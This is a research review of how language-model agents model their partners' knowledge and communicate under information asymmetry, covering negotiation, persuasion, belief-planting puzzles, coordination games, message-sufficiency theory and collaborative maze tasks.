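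After each negotiation, the researchers gave a model the transcript and asked it to name the issue that the partner valued most. In the negotiator's role, the model was right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then gave the same transcript to an outside reader with its own points sheet. The reader was right 66.6% of the time when its sheet matched the partner's, but only 51.6% when it was the inverse of the partner's. Only the sheet changed, so the 15-percentage-point difference must have come from the reader's own interests.

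Most of that difference was an undeserved gain, since the outside reader scored 53.8% with the unaltered sheet, close to its score with the inverse sheet. A reader that projects its own preferences onto the partner will be right whenever the two agree, so a test where partners want the same things will overstate how well a model understands them. Rewriting the partner's messages in a firmer or softer tone had a smaller effect, changing accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior had no effect.

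Li and colleagues also asked the negotiator what its partner believed about the negotiator's own top priority. The answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, even though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that the agents track the conversation much better than the partner's mental state. But the same model answered the questions for both sides. When it predicted the partner's belief, it was largely predicting its own reading of the same transcript, so some of the agreement may just be the model agreeing with itself.

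The negotiations themselves give better evidence that the agents modeled their partners poorly. The agents reached a deal 96% of the time, but 77% of those deals missed the best outcome on the one issue where both sides wanted the same thing. Picking at random from the deals acceptable to both sides would have missed it about 75% of the time.

### From answering questions to choosing what to reveal

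*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, which is stating a partner's beliefs, from *functional* theory of mind, which is acting well on them. Three recent experiments test functional theory of mind.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a speaker that says everything fails. A persuader tried to get a target to choose one of three proposals by revealing facts about their effects. The target started out missing four of the nine facts. If it learned a particular two of those four, it would choose the persuader's favourite, but if it learned all four, it would choose another proposal. In one condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other, it had to find out by asking. The first target was a program that answered questions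 truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, succeeded 65% of the time when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but only 6% of the time when it had to ask, which is no better than revealing facts at random. People succeeded 22% of the time when they could see this information and 29% when they had to ask. Strangely, seeing the information didn't help them, perhaps because they found it hard to work out which two facts would be decisive.

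When they had to ask questions, people asked the target an average of 6.1 and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3 facts. Two facts are enough to win, so people disclosed about the right amount and o3 disclosed far too much. o3 asked about its partner but seems to have made little use of the answers. Moore and colleagues attribute this to a lack of human-like planning about other minds, but acknowledge that o3 could also have general trouble with multi-step planning or with a partner who volunteers so little.

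The result changed when people played the target, with o3 persuading them more often than human persuaders did. This advantage was statistically significant when o3 could see the targets' knowledge and values. People may volunteer information or respond to rhetoric, so a persuader can succeed even while keeping poor track of what they know.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects, without any conversation. To give Liam a false belief about where a clock is, for example, a model could let him see it in the lobby, send him out and then move the clock. Each task had a matching quiz, in which the model read a story that ended with the same beliefs and answered questions about them. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

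| Model | Answered the whole quiz correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 338 | 350 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 355 | 209 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 356 | 160 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 148 |

Quiz scores were a poor guide to which model could act. All four models scored about the same, and GPT-5, by far the best at acting, scored lowest. It completed 74 tasks whose quizzes it had failed. This may be because a model can choose a simple route to the goal when it acts, whereas in the quiz it has to follow a program-generated story. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of all 600 tasks, including those with only true beliefs. It was the only model to beat the human group of 40 online participants, who had passed two practice tasks.

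Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested something closer to the block puzzle, in that a player must allow for a partner's ignorance. Their game, from July 2026, relies on *Schelling points*, which are choices that people who can't communicate will each expect the other to make. Two copies of a model play, for instance, a tailor and a surgeon, and both must pick the same word from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows what:

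- If each knows the other's job, they should pick "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's job, they should pick "scalpel", because the surgeon has only one profession to go on.
- If neither knows, they should pick "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, many of them small, succeeded in only 20 to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. The better-informed player usually caused the failure by choosing "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew about the tailor. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew.

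These scores come from only ten pairs of jobs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios it did so well on. Rocca and colleagues also found many failed games in which a player correctly tracked both players' knowledge in its written reasoning. They conclude that models have trouble turning correct beliefs into good choices. They may be right, but a mistake by either player loses the game for both, so some of those players probably did nothing wrong.

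### Why the results conflict

GPT-5's success at planting beliefs is hard to reconcile with o3's failure to persuade a simple program. The difference may be partly due to GPT-5 being the newer model. Moore and colleagues didn't test GPT-5, and Slater and colleagues didn't test o3, so their results can't show how much of the difference this explains.

The model can't fully explain this, though, because o3 went from 6% to 65% once it could see the target's knowledge and values. The important difference seems to be whether a model is given a record of what its partner knows or has to build one. In the planning task, the characters do nothing unless the model directs them, so it can work out what they know from its own moves. In the word game, the prompt states who knows what. The persuader that has to ask, however, must decide what to find out, remember the answers, and then hold back most of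 what it could say.

The tasks also differ in how much there is to track. A player in the word game needs to track one or two facts about one partner, while a full FANToM scenario requires consistent answers about several people, and the block recordings involve dozens of relations between blocks. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect in parts of the word game but still did worse than people on FANToM.

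A model's own point of view can also interfere with keeping track of what its partner knows. The negotiators and the weaker word-game players tended to draw conclusions about their partner from their own private information. GPT-5 had no private preferences to project in the planning task, because the goal was only to produce the beliefs on its list.

In the block puzzle, the board shows the Director part of what the Builder already knows. The Director must infer the rest from the Builder's moves and questions, with its own picture always in view. Its job is therefore more like the negotiation and the harder version of the persuasion game than like the task on which GPT-5 beat people.

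## What information a message has to carry

Suppose a Director has a perfect record of what the Builder knows. It still has to get the missing facts into a message, and teams of language models often fail at this. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) split the facts of a decision among several agents, so that only the pooled facts pointed to the right choice. Across 15 models, the teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, cite these figures and point out that a final score doesn't show where a team went wrong. They separate three requirements:

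- *Sufficiency*: the format of the message preserves the information that the decision needs.
- *Selection*: the sender picks out the relevant facts and sends them.
- *Utilization*: the recipient uses what it receives correctly.

A Director who could say only "add a block" or "remove a block" would not have a sufficient format. A Director who described the wrong corner would fail at selection. The Builder who took "second level" to mean the wrong layer failed at utilization.

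### Two honest estimates that say nothing

In Chu and Shen's main example, two agents are checking an order. One knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely to have been ordered, and equally likely to have been delivered. If the agents tell each other the types, they know whether the order is right. If they share only their estimates that the types match, each honestly reports 50% whichever type it has seen, and neither learns anything.

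They measure the damage with log loss, which charges a forecaster −log p for having given probability p to what actually happened. A certain and correct forecast costs nothing, and a 50% forecast costs log 2, or about 0.69 (the unit is the nat). The *reporting loss* is the extra cost that even a perfect forecaster pays for receiving the agents' honest probabilities instead of the evidence behind them:

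Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P)

Y is the outcome, S is what everyone knows, U is the agents' private evidence, and P is the set of honest probabilities they derive from that evidence. H is the uncertainty that remains about Y, which equals the lowest average log loss anyone could achieve. The last term is a *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much learning U would reduce the uncertainty about Y for someone who already had S and P. In the connector example, Δ is 0.69 because the estimates remove none of the uncertainty and the types remove all of it.

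Sometimes a message needs to carry only a probability. Suppose three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty, and all of them can see an inspection that is right 75% of the time. Faulty and sound machines are equally common, and the sensors err independently. If everything indicates a fault, the inspection gives odds of 3 to 1 and each sensor multiplies them by 7/3, so each agent reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra copies and leaves about 38 to 1, or 97.4%, the same as the raw readings give. Averaging the reports would leave the team at 87.5%.

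Chu and Shen tested both kinds of task on compressed versions of two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. On the sensor task, the corrected calculation recovered the right probability in all 32 cases. They then added capacity and temperature requirements to the connector task. Combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, compared with 60 out of 60 when a fixed rule forwarded the specifications to a model. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the format caused the whole loss. Always answering "no" would do about as well as combining the probabilities, because 46 of the 64 possible pairs are incompatible under the task's rules.

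A further test varied the reporting loss across nine settings. For the larger model, the measured penalty for sending probabilities was always within 0.02 nats of the predicted loss. The smaller model's penalty differed more from the prediction because the model made mistakes in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

### Proposing an action or reporting a probability

A proposed action usually carries even less than a probability. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compare the two using a puzzle in which Alice sees the signs b₁ and b₃ and Bob sees b₂. Each sign is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The correct action is 1 with the following probability, and otherwise 0:

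p = 0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

Alice speaks, then Bob, then Alice again, and her last message is the team's decision. Suppose b₁ is +1. Alice can't predict the terms that contain Bob's sign, so she puts the probability of action 1 at 0.70 and proposes it. Bob can now work out b₁. He puts the probability at 0.85 if b₂ is +1 and 0.55 if it is −1, and proposes action 1 either way, so Alice learns nothing about b₂ and proposes action 1 again.

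| b₂, b₃ | Bob's probability | Probability given all three signs | Best action | Team's choice using action messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, +1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| −1, −1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

If Bob sends his probability instead, Alice can tell 0.85 from 0.55, infer b₂ and choose the best action in every row. When b₁ is −1, the table is the mirror image. With action messages, Alice therefore misses the best action given all three signs a quarter of the time. The team still picks the correct action 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% with probabilities, because the two actions are almost equally likely to be correct in the row where she goes wrong.

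The weights explain why probabilities seem to work differently in this puzzle and in the connector example. If the first weight were 0 instead of 0.20, Alice would open with 0.50 whatever she saw, like the agent with the connector. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that different combinations of signs always produce different sums. Under this assumption, Bob's 0.55 works partly as a code, which Alice can read because she knows the weights.

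### When stated probabilities mislead

Alice's decoding also depends on Bob's probabilities being *calibrated*, meaning that the things he calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Suppose Bob is underconfident and always reports half the true distance from 0.5, so that 0.85 becomes 0.675 and 0.55 becomes 0.525. Alice expects either 0.85 or 0.55, and both reports are closer to 0.55. If she assumes the closer value, she will always conclude that b₂ is −1, and the team will choose correctly only 50% of the time, which is worse than with plain action messages.

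Shi and colleagues correct a speaker's stated probabilities with a small program trained on past conversations whose right answers are known. The program takes these probabilities and the partner's previous message, and learns how often each action turned out to be correct. Including the partner's message lets the program correct a speaker who drifts towards whatever the partner has just said.

In a maze task adapted from work by Davidson and colleagues, two agents each see half the cells of a six-by-six maze, exchange four messages before every move, and fail at the first wrong move. GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano did no better when they stated probabilities than when they proposed moves, and sometimes did worse. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better with probabilities. Correcting the stated probabilities at least doubled every model's average success rate after four messages.

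Part of that gain arises because every maze runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with an even split between down and right. It helped GPT-5.4-nano about as much as the trained correction did. For GPT-5, the trained correction was slightly better after several messages, which is modest evidence that the models can use finer differences in probability. Shi and colleagues also prompted the models to hurry, so the results may understate what the models could do with more thought.

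GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano almost never succeeded when they received their partner's full written response, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when working alone with the whole map.

Probabilities can be more useful when sent with facts than when sent instead of them. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents built on Qwen3-8B to answer questions in stages. One agent researched part of a question and passed on its answer, its evidence and a probability that the answer was correct. The next agent searched more when that probability was low. The agents averaged 59.0% accuracy, compared with 47.5% for agents trained on the task without confidence reports.

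Hiding the confidence reports from the finished system cut accuracy to 50.0%, and replacing them with random numbers cut it to 49.3%. These drops probably exaggerate the reports' value, because the second agent had learned to rely on them. But in a version where two agents reported to a third, leaving out the main part of the calibration training for the third agent gave an accuracy of 51.8%, lower than the 54.8% of a team with no confidence reports.

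### Answering a question the speaker has not heard

A speaker can easily choose what to say when it knows what its partner wants to find out. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a repair manual with a yes-or-no entry for each error code, showing whether the fault requires service. Another agent knows which code has come up. If the agent with the manual speaks first, its message has to cover every possible code, but if it hears the code first, it can reply with a single entry.

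Computer scientists call this the INDEX problem. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains why no encoding shorter than the manual always works. A manual with n one-bit entries has 2ⁿ possible versions, but a message of n − 1 bits has only half as many possible values, so at least two versions must produce the same message. Those versions differ in some entry, and if the partner needs that entry, its answer will be wrong for one of them. If the partner can first ask for the entry it needs, a 64-entry manual requires only six bits for the question and one for the answer.

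Tolerating some mistakes shortens the message less than one might hope. If all versions of the manual are equally likely, a short proof in *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) implies a minimum message length of n(1 − H(e)) bits, where n is the number of entries, e is the error rate, and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). With 64 entries and one wrong answer in ten, the message needs at least 34 bits.

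Chu and Shen ran the task with manuals of 16 and 64 entries and limited delivered messages to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). When one agent sent its query first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When a program that didn't know the query sent as many labelled entries as would fit, they answered 74 correctly. Many of those 74 answers were guesses, because only seven entries fit and the right one was among them in just 29 cases. In the other 71, the models had to guess, though they could do a little better than chance because exactly half of each manual's entries called for service. When everyone knew the query from the start, the models answered all 100 correctly with either method.

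Language models did worse than the program at filling a one-way message. The smaller Qwen sent 2.8 entries on average and the larger one 4.9, partly because their instructions suggested five at most. The partner received the needed entry in only 10 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger.

Asking no longer helped with these manuals when a program wrote the entries as a compact string, with each character standing for four entries in an agreed order. The whole 64-entry manual and the query then fitted into about 30 tokens, instead of 460 for labelled entries, and the larger Qwen answered all 50 sampled cases correctly. This is consistent with the theory, since the message still contained the whole manual. With 1,024 entries, even the compact string did not fit in 64 tokens, and the model answered 18 of 25 cases correctly, compared with all 25 when the query came first.

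Asking helps only if the question is sent. Google's small Gemma-4-E4B left out the query in 32 of 50 exchanges, nearly always by sending a valid but empty message. It got 35 answers right, compared with 37 with the one-way message. It was right in all 16 exchanges where both the query and the needed entry arrived. The problem recurred in three more runs with some randomness in the model's output, each of which had 26 to 35 missing queries.

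Asking also uses more computation, because it takes three model calls instead of one. Including reasoning, the larger Qwen used about 4,700 tokens per case with the one-way message and 12,200 when the query came first, even though the delivered messages were less than half as long with the query. A team that pays by the token can therefore pay more for asking, despite the shorter messages.

### A complete message can still fail

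When Chu and Shen raised the delivery limit to 256 tokens, the compact string for the 1,024-entry manual arrived in full, but the larger Qwen answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly with a cap of 4,096 reasoning tokens. When they raised that cap to 32,768 and kept the prompts identical, it answered all 25 correctly. The message already contained the information, but the model needed more reasoning tokens to find the right character and decode it.

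Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, find similar problems in more practical work. In one test, an agent had to choose which item of code to work on next and what to do with it. Qwen3.5-9B was right 63.3% of the time from its own limited view, 29.4% when it received everything the other agent had, and 77.5% when a larger model sent it a short message. But a more capable sender isn't always easier to understand. In a test of using software tools, where the agent's own view was usually enough, accuracy was 88.9% without messages, 65.3% with messages from the larger model, and 91.7% with messages from a second copy of Qwen3.5-9B.

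Xie and colleagues also replayed identical messages to different recipients. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5 identified the right item 73% and 74% of the time, respectively. DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose the expected action as well, but GLM-5 got both right only 38% of the time. Recipients that identified the right item but chose the wrong action often chose to read a file when the answer key called for an edit. Reading a file before editing it is reasonable, so some of this gap may reflect different working habits rather than poor use of the message.

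Some messages are unusable because they refer to information without containing it. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined the replies that agents write after a long piece of work. A model standing in for the person who requested the work judged 54% of 480 replies unusable, with rates from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the failed replies mentioned material the person had never seen or used labels the agent had invented while working. The nickname "the tower" caused the same problem in much weaker models. A partner agent, though, might be able to open files that the person hadn't seen.

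Telling the agent who would read its reply made no difference, but listing what the reply had to contain reduced failures from 52% to 43%. The agents seem to have needed help working out what a particular reader needed to be told.

### Knowing what the partner has to decide

The lookup result shows that good wording can't make a short message sufficient when the speaker doesn't know what its partner is trying to decide and any of many unrelated facts might matter. Even with a ToM listener that predicts perfectly how the partner will read each sentence, the speaker still needs to predict the partner's question. If it can narrow 64 possible questions to four, it can send four entries. If it can't narrow them at all, it has to send everything, ask, or accept that the partner will often guess.

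This limit holds for any model, because it follows from counting possible messages. The scores are less certain to hold in other settings. Chu and Shen's tasks are synthetic, a program copied the chosen facts so that senders couldn't garble them, and the models were small or mid-sized. Shi and colleagues' mazes are also artificial, and GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. Better models would probably forget fewer queries and misread fewer strings. It is less clear whether they would also pool facts better, since *Consilience* (2026) cites the 15-model study as finding that neither size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicts how well models do this.

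Unlike in the lookup task, where an outside event fixes the error code, the Director in the block puzzle can often choose which question its message answers, because many correct blocks would advance the game. "Put a large orange block over the middle cell and the corner on your right" supplies both the decision and the facts it needs. The Director loses that freedom once the Builder has its own decision to make. If the Builder is holding a yellow block and deciding which layer it belongs on, even a perfect description of the orange block won't help.

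## Telling and asking in two-agent tasks

The Builder with the yellow block could ask which layer it belongs on. The hard part, spotting the missing information, then moves from the Director, who would have to work out what the Builder doesn't know, to the Builder, who only has to notice what it doesn't know itself. However, asking uses up a turn, and the Director may not answer.

Suppose each message takes one turn. Asking then takes two turns, one for the question and one for the answer. A Director who guesses what the Builder needs takes one turn if the guess is right and three if it is wrong, because the Builder still has to ask. If the guess is right with probability p, telling takes 3 − 2p turns on average, which beats asking only when p is above one half. Telling is therefore faster for a speaker with a good ToM listener and slower for one with a poor ToM listener. (In the lookup task,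 the speaker had almost no chance of guessing the right entry, so asking won easily.)

A speaker can also avoid the guess by telling its partner everything.

### When sending everything works

*AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) tested agents on a puzzle where this is the best strategy. The solution is a row of coloured shapes. Alice knows only the order of the shapes, and Bob knows only the colour of each shape. Each agent sends messages and edits its own copy of the puzzle, and both copies have to be right before the turns run out.

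GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved all 30 puzzles at every size from three pieces to 20, usually by sending all their information in the first two turns. With five pieces and no feedback on their progress, Claude 3.5 solved 67% and GPT-4o solved 43%. These models tended to trade one fact at a time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 11B mostly ignored their partners' messages and solved none, although each solved at least 80% when working alone with all the information.

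Some of the weaker models' mistakes came from wrong beliefs about the partner. In one game between two copies of GPT-4o, Alice assumed that Bob could see Alice's view and asked Bob to confirm that the colours matched. In early trials, some agents shared nothing at all. Cadet and colleagues suspected that these agents thought their partner could see their edits, so they added a line to the prompt explaining that the partner could see only the messages. The published scores therefore come from agents that had some help working out what their partner knew.

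The perfect scores are little evidence that the agents can select what a partner needs to be told, because the task requires no selection. Bob needs the whole order, Alice needs every colour, and neither has any irrelevant facts or a tight limit on message length. An agent that copied its clues into a message without considering its partner would succeed. To test selection, a task has to make some facts harmful to share, as in the persuasion game that o3 lost by revealing too much, or tightly limit message length.

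Results from one of the feedback conditions suggest that unhelpful facts may hurt performance. Claude 3.5 solved 83% of the puzzles when it learned whether each agent's copy was finished, but only 37% when it also learned which pieces were wrong in each copy. An agent can't see its partner's copy, so half of those details were useless to it. GPT-4o also did worse with the extra detail, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better.

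### Why extra turns should never hurt

At Google DeepMind, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, made space scarce. They built five games around private information that is hard to put into a short text:

- In *chess*, each player sees a board from the same game of random moves, and the players have to decide which board came first.
- In *COVR*, each player sees one photograph, and they answer a question about both.
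- In *MD3*, a describer sees one photograph, and a guesser has to find it among six or say that none of them match.
- *Tangram* works in the same way, with four geometric shapes.
- In the *name-game*, each player has a list of 9, 16 or 25 people with five details about each, and they have to find the one person on both lists.

A game lasts 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns, and each player can send 128 tokens in total, divided equally among its own turns. In a two-turn game, one player sends up to 128 tokens and the other answers. In a 16-turn game, each player has eight turns of up to 16 tokens.

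The best possible score with 16 turns is at least as high as with two, because the describer could cut the same 128-token description into eight pieces and send one per turn, while the guesser waited until the last turn to answer. The guesser would then have read the same words as in the two-turn game.

It should often be higher, because the guesser can steer the description. The describer can't see the other photographs, so it can't calculate which words would rule them out, as a pragmatic speaker in the RSA model would. Only the guesser can see, for instance, that two of its photographs show yellow-headed birds that face in opposite directions. In a 16-turn game, the guesser can ask seven questions before it must answer. Three good yes-or-no questions could narrow six photographs to one, leaving four to check that the photograph matches.

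Eisenstein and colleagues describe how much communication a game needs with *levels of interactivity*. A game is at level 0 if the player who answers needs no help and at level 1 if one short message from the partner is enough. At level 2, the partner's message has to respond to something the answering player said. Suppose one player must decide whether its own picture contains more beads than its partner's. It can ask "how many beads?" and hear "three", and this exchange is much shorter than a description of the whole picture. The level also depends on the players, because a better describer may need fewer messages.

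### What the models did with the extra turns

Eisenstein and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of each game with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two small open models, Qwen-VL8B and Gemma3-12B. They tested the Gemini models with and without "thinking", the private reasoning a model does before it replies. Thinking didn't count towards the limit.

Accuracy usually stayed flat or fell as the number of turns increased. Every model got worse at both picture-matching games. On COVR, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with thinking fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16. Without thinking, it rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, so conversation may have partly made up for the missing reasoning. The Gemini models without thinking also improved somewhat at chess.

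Accuracy in the name-game rose substantially with more turns, but mostly through luck. The models tended to propose one person per turn until they happened on a match. A simple program that proposed a random person each turn improved similarly, and with 16 turns it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking.

In the picture games, the models' main problem was stopping too early. With 16 turns available in MD3, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average. In one failed tangram game, Qwen's describer wrote "Black and white geometric pattern with diagonal stripes", and the guesser immediately chose a shape, although guessers were instructed that asking was better than guessing wrongly. As the turns got shorter, the first description contained less information, but the guessers often answered anyway and left most of their tokens unused.

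Excessive agreement doesn't seem to explain the failures. In chess games with eight turns, the Gemini models with thinking often suggested an answer before committing to it. When the partner accepted the suggestion, the answer was right 90% of the time for Flash and 95% for Pro, compared with overall accuracies of 83.4% and 91.4%.

Adding more turns without changing the length of each one didn't reliably help either. In tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash improved consistently on COVR or the picture games, though Gemini 3.5 Flash did get better at chess.

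People had earlier played a version of MD3 by voice, and they found the right picture 86 to 91% of the time, more often than any of the models. Their exchanges averaged 5.5 turns and about 60 words in total. Their version was harder in that they had 12 other pictures to rule out instead of the models' six or fewer, but they never had to consider that none might match. They also had no limit on words or turns, though they had only five minutes to solve as many examples as they could.

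The difference in length is less certain than the difference in accuracy. Sixty words are nearly 80 tokens, and the models nearly always used fewer than 50 tokens per player. People and models differed more clearly in how they spread out their words. People took turns of about ten words, many of them just an "okay" or an "um", and continued until they had the answer.

People also shorten their descriptions as a partner learns them. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, had models describe the same four images six times each to a listener. None of the five models, all now very old, became briefer without instructions. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus became wordier, and matched the human pattern only when the prompt told them to shorten their messages and reuse their earlier words.

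### Row first or column first

Even a speaker that sends everything can fail if its partner interprets the message differently. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reports many such failures among 32 models tested on the half-hidden six-by-six mazes that Shi and colleagues adapted. The two agents had to agree on every move but could write in any format. A separate model then extracted their route from the conversation.

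Each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with the two half-maps side by side. This separates skill at mazes from skill at working with a partner. Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. Nearly all of them did worse again when paired with a copy of themselves. The rules may explain some of that last drop, because a model working alone could review its route before submitting it, while a pair committed to each move as soon as both agreed.

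The researchers scored each pair by how much of the shortest route it had covered. A pair that stopped two steps from the goal in an eight-step maze would score 0.75. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99, and their few recorded failures came from misreading the route. Two copies of GPT-4.1 scored 0.55, and two of the small GPT-5-nano scored 0.38. The best models of late 2026 would probably show no gap on mazes this small.

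One conversation between two copies of Grok 3 shows how easily a pair can go wrong. The first agent listed its cells as pairs of numbers, with the row first, but didn't explain the order. The second agent put the column first. Neither noticed, because the start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same either way round. The second agent then reported a wall at (1,2). The first agent's own map showed an open path there, but it accepted the correction and apologised. They agreed to move down to (2,1), which was where the wall really was. (The first agent had also wrongly listed that cell as open, although its map hid it.)

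The first agent had assumed that its partner would read the numbers as it did, so its ToM listener was a copy of itself. The partner was the same model but still read the numbers differently. A brief note about rows and columns would have prevented the mistake.

### When the stronger model speaks first

OpenAI's o3 usually included that half-sentence. In one opening message, it said it would give the row first and count from zero at the top left. It then listed every cell on its map and asked about two hidden cells next to the start. In its opening message, GPT-4.1-mini described only the cells around the start and asked what its partner could see there.

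When the two models worked together, the result depended on which spoke first:

| First speaker | Second speaker | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

When GPT-4.1-mini opened the conversation, o3 tended to copy its style, suggesting one step at a time and no longer sharing its whole map. A capable model may therefore communicate badly because it copies its partner.

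Davidson and colleagues then tried *relay inference*, in which one model begins a conversation and another takes its place. When o3 wrote only the opening message and two weak models finished the maze, their scores improved substantially. The longer the weak models had been talking before o3 joined, the less it helped.

This is good evidence that the opening matters, since o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote the message and couldn't have given away the route. Which part of the message helped is less clear. Davidson and colleagues credit the shared system of coordinates, but an opening like the one above also gives the partner every cell that o3 could see. Half a maze is only 18 cells, so sending all of them is a good strategy here, as it is in AsymPuzl.

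A wider analysis covered 53 pairings, with 50 conversations from each. The researchers scored each conversation on how well the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and combined them. Pairings with higher scores also got further through the maze, with a correlation of 0.69. Planning several moves ahead was also associated with better results, but only when the agents had first established this common ground. Although the researchers adjusted for the strength of the models, they warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

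Agents can also check with a partner too often. When Claude Sonnet 4 was paired with another copy of itself, it sometimes got stuck asking the copy to confirm the previous move instead of proposing the next one. That pairing scored 0.48, compared with 0.86 when Claude was paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini spoke first.

### Do clarification requests cause success?

Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, studied questions in a simulated home. A Leader had the position of every object, while a Follower could see only two metres ahead. The Leader had to guide the Follower to an object such as an apple. The Leader saw the target in 35.0% of 100 episodes, but the team succeeded in only 17.0%.

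Many instructions failed because the Leader gave them as if the Follower shared its point of view. In one episode, it told the Follower that the apple was "directly to your left", which was true only from where the Leader had started. The Follower turned to its own left and hit a wall. In a successful episode, the Leader told the Follower to walk towards a dining table that the Follower couldn't see. The Follower asked where the table was in relation to a sofa, and the Leader replied with a direction the Follower could use.

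The Follower asked an average of 2.00 questions in successful episodes and 0.99 in failed ones. The Leader gave about 25 instructions in both, so the successful episodes didn't simply involve more talking. Baek and colleagues conclude that questions caused the success.

The correlation between questions and success doesn't establish that asking helps, because a good view could produce both. A Follower that can see a sofa has something to ask about and is also easier to guide than one facing a blank wall. The averages also obscure the fact that roughly seven in ten questions came in episodes that failed. The 17 successes averaged two questions each, for a total of 34, while the 83 failures averaged 0.99 each, for a total of about 82.

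A better test would run the same 100 tasks with and without questions. Baek and colleagues describe both arrangements but don't report separate results for them.

The gap between 35% and 17% is also weak evidence of poor communication. An agent with full sight reached the target only 16% of the time when it worked alone, so the Follower might have failed many of these tasks even with perfect directions. The same copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both roles, with the Leader's information in its prompt and an instruction to ignore that information when acting as the Follower, which is a poor imitation of a partner who doesn't know it. Chance played a large part too. When the researchers reran failed tasks with twice as many steps allowed, six of the seven new successes by an agent with the Follower's limited sight didn't need the extra steps.

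### Agents that may only tell or only ask

*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of comparison that the Leader study lacks. Two agents on opposite sides of a virtual table sort objects into four corner bins. Each can reach only the two bins on its own side and a shared area in the middle. Each also has some of the clues, for example that two objects belong in the same row. Moving an object, sharing a clue or asking a question takes a turn.

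The researchers trained small models on example games under four sets of rules, then tested them on 300 new games. They also tried adding a checker, a program that looks at up to four possible actions and picks the first that is allowed, isn't a repeat and fits the known clues. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it reasoned in writing before each action.

| What the agents may do | Games won | Games won with the checker | Shared clues that were repeats, without the checker |
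|---|---|---|---|
| Tell and ask | 58.7% | 89.3% | 59.9% |
| Ask, and answer questions | 56.7% | 82.7% | 0.9% |
| Tell only | 37.0% | 65.3% | 79.4% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% | |

Without the checker, agents that could ask beat agents that could only tell in all six comparisons, which covered three models with and without written reasoning. This is much better evidence that asking helps than the correlation in the Leader study, because the researchers controlled who could ask. The evidence is still imperfect because each version learned from different example games.

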